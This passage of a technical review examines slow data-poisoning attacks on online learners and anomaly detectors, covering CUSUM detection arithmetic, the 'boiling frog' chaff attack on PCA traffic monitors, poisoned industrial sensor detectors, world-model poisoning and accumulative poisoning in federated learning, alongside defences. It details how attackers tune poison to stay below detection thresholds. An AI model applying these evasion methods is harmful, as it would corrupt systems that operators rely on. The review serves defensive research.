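An attacker who aims for a smaller displacement has a better chance of avoiding detection, because the evidence grows with the square of the displacement. For a target of 0.15σ, the expected total stays below 5 only if the attack lasts between about 30 and 430 samples. Chance also matters, since an attacker can set off the alarm with an expected total of 3 or escape with an expected total of 7.

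### Does the window survive a better attack?

This window closes only if the attacker shifts every sample equally, which is inefficient. By the end of a long attack, most of the early samples have little effect on the learner's average, but the detector has already counted them as evidence. A better plan makes each shift proportional to its sample's weight in the final average. The shifts then grow by about 1% per sample and end at about one standard deviation.

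With this plan, the total evidence falls as the attack gets longer, levelling off near 25 nats after a few memory lengths. An attack of 1,000 samples leaves slightly less evidence than one of 100. Because taking longer doesn't add evidence, the attacker has no reason to finish quickly against this learner and detector.

The outcome is different for other learners. If a learner adds ηx to its parameter w for each sample x and never pulls w back, a displacement of 0.5σ needs a shift of 50σ/T. The total evidence is then 1,250/T nats, so a slower attack is always harder to detect. By contrast, if a learner gives equal weight to all past data and starts with n clean samples, the total evidence is lowest when the attack also lasts n samples, and it rises for longer attacks. No other pattern of shifts avoids this rise, because all the samples count equally.

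The table compares the total evidence, in nats, for a displacement of 0.5σ. The equal-weight learner starts with 1,000 clean samples.

| Learner and attack | 10 samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential average, constant shift | 137 | 31 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Exponential average, best growing shift | 137 | 29 | 25 | 25 |
| No forgetting (w grows by ηx) | 125 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
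| Equal-weight average | 12,751 | 1,513 | 500 | 1,513 |

The last three rows follow a single rule. Even on clean data, a learner fluctuates by chance. If the attacker uses the best pattern of shifts, the total evidence is half the square of the displacement, with the displacement measured in standard deviations of the chance fluctuation that builds up during the attack. For the exponential average, this standard deviation levels off at 0.071σ. A displacement of 0.5σ is about seven times as large, so the total evidence is half of seven squared, or roughly 25.

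The learner that never pulls its parameter back keeps drifting further by chance. After 10,000 clean samples, it has typically drifted by σ, which easily hides a push of 0.5σ. Few useful learners behave this way throughout, but parts of a large model may, since clean training sometimes leaves a backdoor untouched.

The minimum evidence left by a long attack on an exponential average is close to (displacement/σ)²/η, so it is proportional to the memory length, 1/η. With η = 0.001, moving the average by 0.5σ leaves at least 250 nats. A learner with a longer memory fluctuates less, so the same displacement is easier to detect.

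Inspectors are more likely to catch an attack that uses more samples, however small the shifts are. Suppose the defender independently audits each sample with a probability of 0.1%, and an audit always exposes poison. The audit has to check where the sample came from, perhaps by looking at the account that sent it, because a tiny shift would look normal. The chance that T poisoned samples all escape auditing is 0.999^T, which is about 90% for 100 samples, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000.

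These audits again limit how long the attacker can take. Stretching the best attack from 100 samples to 1,000 lowers the chance of passing the audits from 90% to 37%. Against the exponential average, this reduces the statistical evidence only from 29 nats to 25. Against the learner that never forgets, it reduces the evidence from 12.5 nats to 1.25, which might be worth the risk. Stretching the attack to 10,000 samples would almost guarantee exposure.

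### What the detector needs to know

These calculations favour the defender by assuming that the defender knows the distribution of clean data and the size of the shift, that honest data doesn't drift, and that the detector sees every sample. They also assume that the attacker can alter every sample, whereas an attacker who controls only part of the traffic faces the cap described earlier.

The defender's last advantage is that the detector examines every sample. If it examined only one in ten, it would collect a tenth of the evidence. For a displacement of 0.5σ, the best slow attack on the exponential average would then leave about 2.5 nats of evidence instead of 25, which is below the detection threshold.

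Not knowing the size of the shift is a bigger problem for detecting slow attacks than fast ones. If the defender sets CUSUM to look for a shift of δ and the real shift is s, both in standard deviations, the average evidence per sample is δs − δ²/2. This is positive only if s is more than half of δ. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) describes how an attacker on a power grid could exploit this. The attacker chooses false readings whose distribution is as close to normal data as to the attack that the detector expects, so CUSUM's running total does not tend to rise. Attacks that stop and start can also take longer to detect, because CUSUM is designed for changes that persist.

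But a total that doesn't tend to rise can still reach the threshold by chance. The next table uses a standard approximation for Gaussian data to show the average number of samples before an alarm when CUSUM is set to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

| Actual shift in the mean | Threshold 5 | Threshold 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 116,000 |
| 0.25σ | 140 | 1,900 |
| 0.3σ | 104 | 940 |
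| 0.5σ | 38 | 120 |
| 1σ | 10 | 20 |

At a threshold of 5, a shift of 0.5σ sets off the alarm after an average of 38 samples, even though the evidence it provides averages zero. An attacker who wants to last for hundreds of samples therefore has to keep the shift well below 0.5σ. This also limits the damage, because a constant shift of s can never move the exponential average by more than s.

The table also shows that concept drift protects slow attacks much more than fast ones. Suppose that honest emails become longer by 0.3σ in December. At a threshold of 5, false alarms then come every 104 messages instead of every 940. The engineers can restore the old rate by raising the threshold to 9.8, but detecting an attack with a shift of 1σ then takes 20 samples instead of 10, and detecting one with a shift of 0.25σ takes 1,900 instead of 140. An attack with a smaller shift than the honest drift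 also sets off fewer alarms than the drift does.

The detector can estimate the expected shift from the data instead of fixing it in advance. *Quickest Change Detection* describes a version that tries every possible starting point and shift, and uses the combination that best explains the recent samples. When false alarms must be very rare, it detects the change almost as quickly as a detector given the correct shift. Because the calculation may require all past data, practical versions use a limited window. A window of 1,000 samples can provide only 1.25 nats of evidence for a shift of 0.05σ, too little to reach a threshold of 5.

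If the defender is also unsure about the clean distribution, a robust test compares the clean and attacked distributions that are hardest to tell apart. The test limits false alarms for every clean distribution the defender has allowed for. Allowing for more variation in the clean data brings the two compared distributions closer together, so detection takes longer.

Kurt and colleagues recommend running three detectors together. One checks each new set of readings for a sudden jump, one is a form of CUSUM, and the third checks whether a recent window of readings still fits the normal distribution, without assuming any particular attack. They added the third because small false readings that have little effect at first can do harm over a long period. The combination covers more kinds of attack but raises false alarms more often than any of the three alone.

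### Is effective poison always detectable?

An attacker would gain little by going slowly if every successful attack had to leave detectable traces. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this kind for classifiers with backdoors. The theorem's meaning depends on their definition of "effective".

Their method gives every possible label for an input a score between 0 and 1, which measures how well the label fits a given data set. The labels that score above a cut-off r form the prediction set. Now take an input that contains the trigger. The attack is effective on it if two conditions hold:

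- With the clean data, the attacker's label scores below r and below the correct label.
- With the poisoned data, the attacker's label is the only one that scores above r.

The clean and poisoned prediction sets then share no label. If both data sets were clean and independent, the probability of this would be at most 1 − (1−r)², or about 10% when r is 0.05. A defender who finds such disagreements much more often than that has good reason to suspect poisoning.

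This proof relies mainly on its definition of an effective attack, which requires the two prediction sets to disagree completely. The test checks for exactly that disagreement. The theorem is still useful for strong backdoors, which do change a model's predictions this clearly, but a weaker attack can do harm without meeting the definition. In an experiment on small photographs, the lowest rate of poisoning produced a backdoor that worked on 69% of images with the trigger, and the detector missed 48% of the poisoned images. With five times as much poison, the backdoor worked on 98% and the detector missed about 6%.

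The theorem doesn't cover data streams. It assumes that the clean data is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the samples would not change their joint probability. Concept drift breaks this assumption, and Esfandiari and colleagues explicitly exclude time series. The defender also needs a reference set known to be clean, but doesn't know how large it has to be. The theorem doesn't give a detection delay either. A defender might compare a frozen clean version of a learner with its latest version, but drift in clean data could also make their outputs differ.

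When data depends on its own past, an attacker can hide poisoning in other ways. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) considers a machine whose next state depends on its present state and a control input. Engineers often choose the inputs at random while learning how a machine responds. In one example, the attacker replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. No test of the inputs alone can detect the change, however many samples it uses, because the KL divergence between the true and false inputs is zero. Yet the estimated effect of the input, which should be 0.5, shrinks towards zero as the data accumulates.

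Engineers who test the relationship between inputs and states would detect the false records. After 1,000 samples, a statistic that measures how strongly the input affects the machine was 233 with the true records and 0.15 with the false ones. Russo later designed an attack that also passes standard tests of the model's errors and of the correlations between them.

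## What happened when gradual attacks were tested?

The calculations in the last section describe simple learners whose defenders know what clean data looks like. Researchers have also tested gradual attacks on real network traffic, on data from a water-treatment plant and in simulations. Many of the attacks got past the filters, but the time and the amount of poison they needed varied widely.

### A detector that retrains every week

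Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a program that monitors a backbone network, the set of high-capacity links between an internet provider's regional hubs. The program looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with so much traffic that it can no longer serve its users.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions (four, in this case) describe most of the normal variation. Let y be the list of traffic volumes on all the links at one moment, measured relative to their averages, and let P be the projection onto those four directions. The part of y that they do not explain is the residual:

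r = y − Py.

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold.

The attacker controls equipment at one hub and plans to send a flood along a particular route. In the week before the flood, the attacker adds useless traffic, called chaff, to that route in widely varying amounts. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so the chaff turns one of these directions towards the poisoned route. When the flood comes, most of it lies along a direction that the detector treats as normal, so the residual is small.

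For example, suppose a network has two links whose traffic normally rises and falls together by the same amount, and the detector keeps one direction. A flood on the first link alone leaves a residual of 71% of its size. If the attacker first adds chaff to that link, the residual falls to 53% when the chaff has the same standard deviation as the normal traffic, and to 23% when it has twice that standard deviation.

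Rubinstein and colleagues used data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. Each week of data contained 2,016 readings, one every five minutes, for each of 54 links. Without poison, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of chaff that raised traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%. The most effective method used the link's current traffic to add chaff that exaggerated its natural peaks. Keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector.

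At a 24% evasion rate, the detector would still catch about three floods in four. An attacker who wanted to evade it more often could add more chaff or take longer.

### Three weeks instead of one

In a follow-up paper, *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) explained how weekly retraining helps an attacker who adds chaff gradually. Traffic patterns change, so the operators train a new model every week on the previous week's data, after removing any readings that the current model flagged. If the attacker suddenly adds a lot of chaff, the model may flag it, and the operators would then discard it. If the attacker increases the chaff slowly, each week's amount passes as normal under a model trained on slightly less chaff from the week before. Rubinstein and colleagues named this the "Boiling Frog" method.

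In the 2008 experiments, increasing the traffic by 5% each week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection, up from 24% in the one-week attack. Some of the improvement may come from the larger volume rather than the extra time, because three successive increases of 5% leave traffic about 16% above normal, compared with an average of 10% in the one-week attack. But *ANTIDOTE* also reports that the gradual method could raise the rate of missed floods as high as the faster methods did, with far less chaff. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* likewise reports that a moderate increase in duration greatly reduces the volume of chaff.

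Like Kloft and Laskov's moving ball, this detector shifts with the data it accepts, but it discards old data more abruptly. Each model is trained only on data from the week before, so a single clean week removes the poison completely. The attacker can spend three weeks or ten increasing the chaff, but has to send the flood in the week after the last poisoned one.

### Replacing variance with medians

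ANTIDOTE is also the name of the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed. PCA measures variation by variance, which a few extreme readings can dominate. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their median. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, the variance rises to 409, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

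ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which this more stable measure is largest. The original alarm threshold was calculated as if prediction errors followed a bell curve, but large errors were more common than that in the real traffic, so ANTIDOTE sets its threshold using a distribution that allows for them.

With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector performed little better than random guessing. ANTIDOTE was much better at limiting the attacker's success and rejected more of the poisoned training data. It protected nearly every route through the network and lost almost no accuracy when there was no poison. A later account, *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), reports that the robust detector also raised significantly fewer false alarms than the original when both were poisoned.

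An attacker who alters more than half of the readings can move even a median as far as they like, so the defence works best against chaff that arrives in occasional bursts.

### Small lies about distance

Some systems, such as network coordinate systems, update after every message instead of once a week. A network coordinate system gives each computer a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. Vuze, a popular file-sharing program, used one. Each computer works out its position from what other computers report, and some of those reports may be false.

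Other researchers had proposed filters that reject reports too far from the expected values. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012), which was presented at a conference in 2009, showed that small, consistent lies could defeat these filters. Suppose a filter accepts any reported position within 5 milliseconds of the last accepted one. An attacker who shifts the position by 4 milliseconds in the same direction with each report could move it 100 milliseconds from the true position in 25 reports. If the filter measured from the true position instead, it would reject the second report, which is 8 milliseconds away.

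The gradual attack was more disruptive than the cruder attacks the filters were designed to stop. Chan-Tin and colleagues concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure a network coordinate system.

### Sensors in a water plant

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and valves in response to sensor readings. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings and then reconstructs it. Physical laws link the readings. For example, a tank's water level depends on the flow in and out. If a reading doesn't fit the normal pattern, the network reconstructs it badly, and the detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

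The attacker controls a sensor and wants to report a false value, such as a low water level when the tank is full, without triggering the alarm. The detector retrains regularly on new readings that caused no alarm, so the attacker sends a series of false readings, each a little closer to the value they want to report. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

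In the simplest test, the readings followed a repeating wave between −1 and 1. The attacker could hide a change of up to 0.4, but the largest of these changes required more poisoned samples than the training set had clean ones. Changes above 0.4 caused an alarm, either on the poisoned samples or on normal readings. When the detector checked short overlapping sequences, as industrial detectors usually do, the attacker could not hide any significant change that pushed the wave above its normal peak.

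Kravchik and Shabtai then used data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The data included ten suitable attacks with false sensor readings, and poisoning could not hide any of them at full size. After they scaled the attacks down, four of the ten went undetected. Adding two related sensors to the detector's model stopped three of these. The fourth had never exceeded the alarm threshold, so it needed no poison. When they lowered the threshold, poisoning could not hide it.

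They suggested two reasons for this resistance. A false reading has to agree with other readings that obey the same physical laws. The network was also small, so training it to accept the false pattern tended to spoil its reconstruction of normal data.

### Why did later attacks succeed?

A year later, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai successfully poisoned the same type of detector. Each of the seven SWaT attacks they tested worked in at least some settings. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues extended the tests to two other water systems and a simulated chemical plant.

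The next table shows how many poisoned samples the simpler of the two methods needed for five of the SWaT attacks. The sequence length is the number of consecutive readings that the detector reconstructs together. The search stopped after 300 attempts.

| Sequence length | Attack 7 | Attack 33 | Attack 36 | Attack 31, stricter threshold | Attack 16, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
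| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 31 | failed |
| 20 | 6 | 11 | 35 | 29 | failed |
| 30 | 15 | 19 | 32 | 39 | failed |

Longer sequences usually made the attack harder, because a false reading has to fit with more of its neighbours. A lower threshold also made attack 16 harder. At the usual setting of 0.2, where 1 is the full range of normal readings, the attack needed only one or two samples at any sequence length, but at 0.1 it worked only against the shortest sequences. The defenders could have lowered the threshold to 0.05 without causing any false alarms on the SWaT data, so the usual setting made the attack easier than necessary.

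Larger false readings generally needed more poison. In tests with artificial waves, the better method could hide changes of up to 90% of the wave's range if the false readings stayed within normal values, but at most 30% to 40% if they went beyond the normal peak.

These three factors explain much of the variation within the later studies, but not all of the difference from the 2020 result. Kravchik and Shabtai failed to hide attack 33 from a detector that used four sensors, short sequences and a threshold of 0.2, even after reducing the attack's size to 0.25. In the later studies, two poisoned samples were enough to hide a version of size 1 from a detector with the same sensors, sequence length and threshold. The later studies measured an attack's size somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

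The later studies also trained the network differently and built the attacks by altering clean recordings. They used altered recordings because the SWaT recordings contain only the false values that the sensors reported during an attack, while an attacker would also know the true ones. In an altered clean recording, the other sensors continue as normal, whereas in a real attack the plant may react to the false reading. The experiments did not test these changes separately, so it isn't clear which of them made poisoning easier.

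### How long would it take?

In these experiments, the detector retrained after every poisoned sample, so the sample counts in the table are also the numbers of retraining rounds. Attack 7 takes one round if the detector uses sequences of two readings and 15 rounds if it uses sequences of 30. At a plant that retrains weekly, the 15-round version would last about 15 weeks, assuming the attacker can make only one step of progress per round.

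Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time, their methods could make the detector accept almost any false reading, except those beyond a fixed limit on the network's output. They considered such attacks impractical because normal changes in the plant would make the poison ineffective and a human operator would be more likely to notice a long attack. Both arguments support the view that an attacker must finish within a limited time, but the experiments did not measure how long the poison would last in a real plant or when an operator would notice.

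A defender can make the attack take longer by running two detectors with different sequence lengths and responding to an alarm from either one. On artificial data, a change of half the wave's range took eight poisoned samples against a detector with a sequence length of 2, five against one with a length of 22, and 62 against both together. Using longer sequences alone reduced detection performance only slightly. Increasing the length from 1 to 40 lowered the overall detection score on SWaT from 0.846 to 0.824.

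### A plant that reacts to the poison

Kravchik and colleagues used a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, to test how a working plant responds to false readings, which recorded data can't show. The attacker falsified one sensor's readings to force a shutdown in another part of the plant. The plant's controllers responded to the poisoned readings as if they were real, which changed other readings and sometimes risked causing a shutdown too early. The attacker therefore needed one extra model to predict the plant's reaction and another to estimate the chance of a shutdown.

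All four attacks tested succeeded, with 4 to 11 poisoned samples each. Without poisoning, the attacks caused 73 to 349 alerts each. After poisoning, three caused none, and the fourth caused 71 immediately before the shutdown, too late to help the operators.

The plant's reactions also affected the timing. The attacker had to leave gaps between poisoned samples so the plant could recover. The attacker then had to wait until a shutdown was likely before starting the final attack, and in one run this wait was long. An attacker might therefore finish poisoning the detector and still miss a deadline because the plant was not in a suitable state.

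The simulation favored the attacker in some respects. Kravchik and colleagues recorded the poisoned run and trained the detector on the recording afterwards, rather than retraining it while the plant was running. The attacker also had full knowledge of the detector. In separate tests on artificial data, poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 settings when the defender used a different type of neural network, although it made the attack look less unusual to that network.

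### Detecting drift in simulated robots

To hide a slow attack, the attacker has to know how slow it must be. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied this question with four simulated robots. Each robot had a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next. Hong gradually corrupted each robot's observations of its own speed and checked whether the model's prediction errors would reveal the corruption. Neither the model nor the detector kept learning during the test, so the experiment tested detection, not poisoning.

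Each run began with 300 clean steps, followed by up to 700 steps in which the corruption grew at a constant rate. Hong tested 16 rates and three kinds of detector, which flagged a high average error, unusually variable errors or individual large errors. In every case, detection went from rare to almost certain over a narrow range of rates. This threshold varied from 0.0001 per step for the most sensitive setting on one robot to 0.012 for the least sensitive on another. Larger and more accurate world models had almost the same thresholds as smaller ones.

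An attacker could exploit such a threshold by staying just below it, but would have trouble finding it in advance. The thresholds on one robot did not reliably predict those on another, even for the same detector. The world model's normal error was also a poor predictor, since the robot with the smallest normal error had the highest threshold.

None of the detectors detected corruption that rose and fell in a regular wave. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative errors cancelling out over each cycle. But the size of the corruption may also have contributed, because "intensity" means the increase per step for steady drift and the peak for the wave. At an intensity of 0.01, steady drift adds up to 7 after 700 steps, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. The strongest wave, with a peak of 0.5, is better compared with steady drift of about 0.0007 per step, which also reaches about 0.5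 by the end of the run. For three of the four robots, some detector settings had thresholds below that rate and others had thresholds above it. The shape of the drift therefore probably matters, but less than the comparison at equal intensities suggests.

A wave is also a poor way to poison a learner. Hong's wave repeated every 100 steps. If it reached a learner that tracks an average with η = 0.01, the average would swing by only about 16% of the wave's height, with no lasting shift. A wave is more useful for misleading the robot immediately.

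Hong also found that a fast attack can succeed before a detector responds. With drift of 0.05 per step, a one-legged robot called Hopper fell over after an average of 25 steps, but the detector needed about 50 steps of corrupted data to respond. Hopper fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift, so this result may not apply to more stable robots.

CUSUM, the running-total test from the previous section, raised false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift. This happened because the world model's errors varied too much from one part of a run to another to fit a single clean distribution.

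### Restrained poison in a world model

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) poisoned the world models that simulated robots used to plan their movements. Each model trained on a million clean records of what happened after an action, then updated itself on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could falsify the outcome in up to 500 of the new records. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how closely the false outcomes had to resemble the model's ordinary errors.

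Before the update, a defender used the CUSUM test to screen the new records, which came in sequences of 100 or 500 steps. Hu, Sun and Zheng calibrated the test on clean data and reported results for two tasks. The score in the table is the probability that a poisoned sequence looks more suspicious than a clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Restraint | Score | Poisoned sequences flagged | Clean sequences flagged |
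|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

In the pushing task, CUSUM clearly responded to the aggressive attack but missed 60% of the poisoned sequences. It could barely distinguish the restrained attack from clean data. The walking results are much less certain because they compare only ten poisoned sequences with ten clean ones. With so few sequences, random variation typically moves the score by about 0.13, so even the score of 0.665 might be due to chance.

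The restrained attack also did less damage. In the pushing task, it lowered the robot's performance by about 8%, while random changes that deviated from the model's predictions by a similar amount lowered it by about 17%. The restrained attack did more harm in some other tasks, including a 25% drop for a simulated running dog, but Hu, Sun and Zheng did not report CUSUM results for that task. The pushing result therefore doesn't show that a highly damaging attack can evade CUSUM.

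One defence discards the records with the largest errors before training. In the walking task, it made the attack more effective, perhaps because it discarded clean records and kept poisoned ones. Adding clean records while keeping the number of poisoned records fixed weakened the attack but did not stop it.

The attacker in this experiment made each false record less extreme but inserted them all in a single update, so the results concern the effect of milder records more than the effect of a longer attack.

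### Which results can be compared?

The experiments measured time in different units and counted different things as success.

| Study | When the system updates | What the attacker alters | Length of the attack | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues | weekly | traffic on one route | 1 to 3 weeks | missed floods |
| Chan-Tin and colleagues | continuously | reports to other computers | many reports | errors in the map |
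| Kravchik and Shabtai | after each poisoned sample | usually one sensor | depends on the attack's size | no alarm during the final attack |
| Kravchik and colleagues | after each poisoned sample | one sensor | 1 to 39 samples in the table above | no alarm during the final attack |
| Hong | never | observations of speed | up to 700 steps | drift goes unnoticed |
| Hu, Sun and Zheng | once | up to 10% of new records | one update | worse performance |

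Only Rubinstein and colleagues compared a fast poisoning attack with a slow one on the same system. They found that extra weeks reduce the amount of chaff, which is the most direct evidence that going slowly helps an attacker. The coordinate and industrial experiments show that gradual poison can pass a filter that updates its definition of normal from the data it accepts, but not how much the attacker gained by going slowly.

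The table does not show that an industrial detector resists poisoning for longer than a network detector. Fifteen retraining rounds could take 15 days or 15 months, depending on the plant, and the number of rounds changes with the threshold and sequence length. The industrial attacker also knew the detector's entire design, while Rubinstein and colleagues' one-week attack required knowing only the current traffic on one link.

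In the network and industrial experiments, the attackers faced filters that check one reading or a short sequence at a time, and none had to evade CUSUM or another sequential detector. If the readings on one of Abilene's links were independent and had a standard deviation of 30% of their average, a lasting increase of 5% would be a shift of 0.17 standard deviations and would provide about 0.014 nats of evidence per reading. With a threshold of 5, CUSUM would then detect the first week's increase after about 360 readings, or 30 hours.

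Real traffic would make this much harder. It follows daily and weekly cycles, and successive readings resemble one another, so 360 of them contain less evidence than the calculation assumes. Legitimate growth of 5% would also set off the alarm, so the operators would have to find the cause before the attacker sent the flood.

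## Can an attack build up quietly and strike in one step?

Engineers who run an online learner often track its accuracy on examples with known answers. Suppose the imaginary spam filter sorts 95% of a fixed test set correctly, and the engineers stop training if accuracy falls below 93%. An attack that lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points per update triggers the stop after about 20 updates. An attack ten times slower triggers it after about 200 updates, but the filter has still lost only two points. Going slowly doesn't evade this check, because the test set stays the same while the model changes.

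The attacker can do more damage than that only between two checks. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that slowly prepares the model while its accuracy stays almost normal. A single update on one particular group of samples, the trigger batch, then makes the model's accuracy collapse.

### Making a model fragile

Normally, training a model on one batch of clean images also helps it with other clean images, because the gradients for the two sets point in similar directions. The preparation makes these gradients point in opposing directions. The prepared model still gives good answers, but an update on a batch of clean images now makes it worse.

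Let V be a set of clean test examples, B the trigger batch, w₀ the model before the attack and w the prepared model. The attacker tries to

minimise ∇ℓ(w; V) · ∇ℓ(w; B), subject to ℓ(w; V) ≤ ℓ(w₀; V) + γ.

The more negative the product is, the more an update on B raises the loss on V. Zhan and colleagues used the same kind of product to analyse backdoors. The tolerance γ limits how much worse the model may become during the preparation. The attack is a form of planning over a stream in which almost all of the reward comes at the end.

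This trigger is training data and damages the model's answers in general, whereas a backdoor's trigger is part of an input to the finished model.

### A collapse in one update

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on clean data for 40 epochs (passes through the training images), or 20,000 updates, which brought its accuracy to 83.38%. After 1,000 poisoned updates, its accuracy was still 82.09%. One more update, on a trigger batch of clean images, cut it to 27.66%. Without this preparation, a poisoned batch lowered the accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

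These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send model updates to a server that adds them together. The attacker altered the updates directly rather than the images. The server used gradient clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set limit. The table shows the accuracy after the final update for different limits, with the attack's other settings unchanged.

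| Clipping limit | Poisoned batch, no preparation | Clean batch after 1,000 prepared updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without clipping, an attacker has little need to prepare. A more exaggerated version of the unprepared attack reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Preparation makes the most difference at moderate clipping limits, which stop one very large update but not a thousand modest ones. The tightest limit almost stopped both attacks on CIFAR-10, though clipping also slows honest learning. Clipping was less effective on images of handwritten digits, in a test that clipped each component of an update separately. Accuracy there still fell to 51% at the tightest limit after only 200 updates of preparation.

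More preparation produced a bigger collapse. The attacker could also save time by poisoning the trigger batch:

| Updates of preparation | Accuracy after a clean trigger | Accuracy after a poisoned trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| 100 | 77.7% | 61.9% |
| 200 | 63.0% | 34.4% |
| 500 | 41.7% | 15.6% |

Interrupting the preparation after 50 updates would therefore have left an attacker who relied on a clean trigger with nothing.

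The attack was much weaker when the attacker could only make small changes to training images. In the main tests with this limit, the final update lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points. The 12-point drop also required changing the learner's training settings, which someone who only supplies images could not do. Without that change, the largest drop was 11 points.

All of these models used a learning rate of 0.1 during clean training. The damage from one update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a learner with a much lower rate should be harder to break in a single step. The experiments measured accuracy immediately after the trigger, so they don't show how quickly further clean training would repair the model.

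### What the attacker needs

Pang and colleagues assumed the attacker can see the model's parameters throughout. This is realistic in federated learning, where the server sends each participating device the current model. It is less realistic for a company that keeps its model private, although Bose and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to infer the parameters from the model's predictions.

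Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, examined a related assumption for models that adapt to the unlabelled inputs they receive in use. Their attacker knew the original model but could not see its later updates or other users' data. The attacker trained an approximate copy on the model's responses and did about as well as one with full access. Su and colleagues still found these models more robust than earlier studies had suggested. They did not test accumulative poisoning, which requires a copy accurate enough to predict the effect of one future update.

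The attacker may also need a large share of the data. In the image tests, the final drop was 12.0 points when every image in each batch was altered and 6.2 points when 10% were. Pang and colleagues calculate that two fully poisoned epochs after 40 clean ones are only 4.8% of the data the model has seen. That figure makes the attack look easier than it is, because the attacker must control all of the data for those two epochs.

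In federated learning, one malicious device in a hundred can be enough for a one-step attack if the server clips only the combined update. The device has to know what the others will send so that it can cancel their contributions and substitute its own. If the server instead clips each device's update before adding them, the attacker's influence grows only in proportion to the number of devices it controls.

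The attacker also has to prepare the model for a particular trigger batch. An attacker who will supply that batch knows what it contains, but one who relies on other people's data has to predict what it will contain and when it will arrive. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) considers attackers who cannot control the order in which their samples reach the model. Such attackers would find it difficult to arrange a strike that depends on one exact batch.

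### Could a defender see the preparation?

Filters that look for unusual images may not help. Pang and colleagues ran four anomaly detectors on their poisoned images, and the images from the preparation scored as less unusual than ordinary poisoned images. A defender could also test a batch's effect on a copy of the model before the real model learns from it, as Nelson and colleagues did with spam. This should expose a trigger batch, but it would not undo the preparation.

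Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, looked for the preparation by giving the same sample to the current model and an older saved version, then measuring how much their predictions differed. The attacker designs each poisoned sample for the current model, so the older model's prediction tends to differ.

A defender who keeps only recent versions of the model to compare with the current one could miss the attack. In one network, VGG-11, the disagreement between the current model and a version from four epochs earlier was lower on poisoned samples (0.33) than on clean ones (0.52). With a version from 36 epochs earlier, the disagreement was higher on poisoned samples (14.5) than on clean ones (5.7).

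Zhu and colleagues used this comparison to decide which samples to correct before the model learned from them. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who altered images. The model had an accuracy of 86.3% at the start of the test.

| Defence | Accuracy before the trigger | Accuracy after the trigger | Accuracy with no attack | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% | 0.02 |
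| Gradient clipping | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% | 0.03 |
| Correcting every sample | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 0.37 |
| Correcting suspicious samples | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% | 0.32 |

The new method gave the best protection, but clipping came within about two points of it and took less than a tenth of the time.

In Zhu and colleagues' test without a defence, this attack was also far from quiet. Accuracy had already fallen by more than ten points when the attacker struck, after just one batch of preparation, so an ordinary accuracy monitor could have raised an alarm before the trigger arrived. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, instead describes accumulative poisoning as slow and as causing no immediate loss of accuracy. How well the attack stays hidden therefore depends on how much damage the attacker wants, how fast they want it, and how much access they have.

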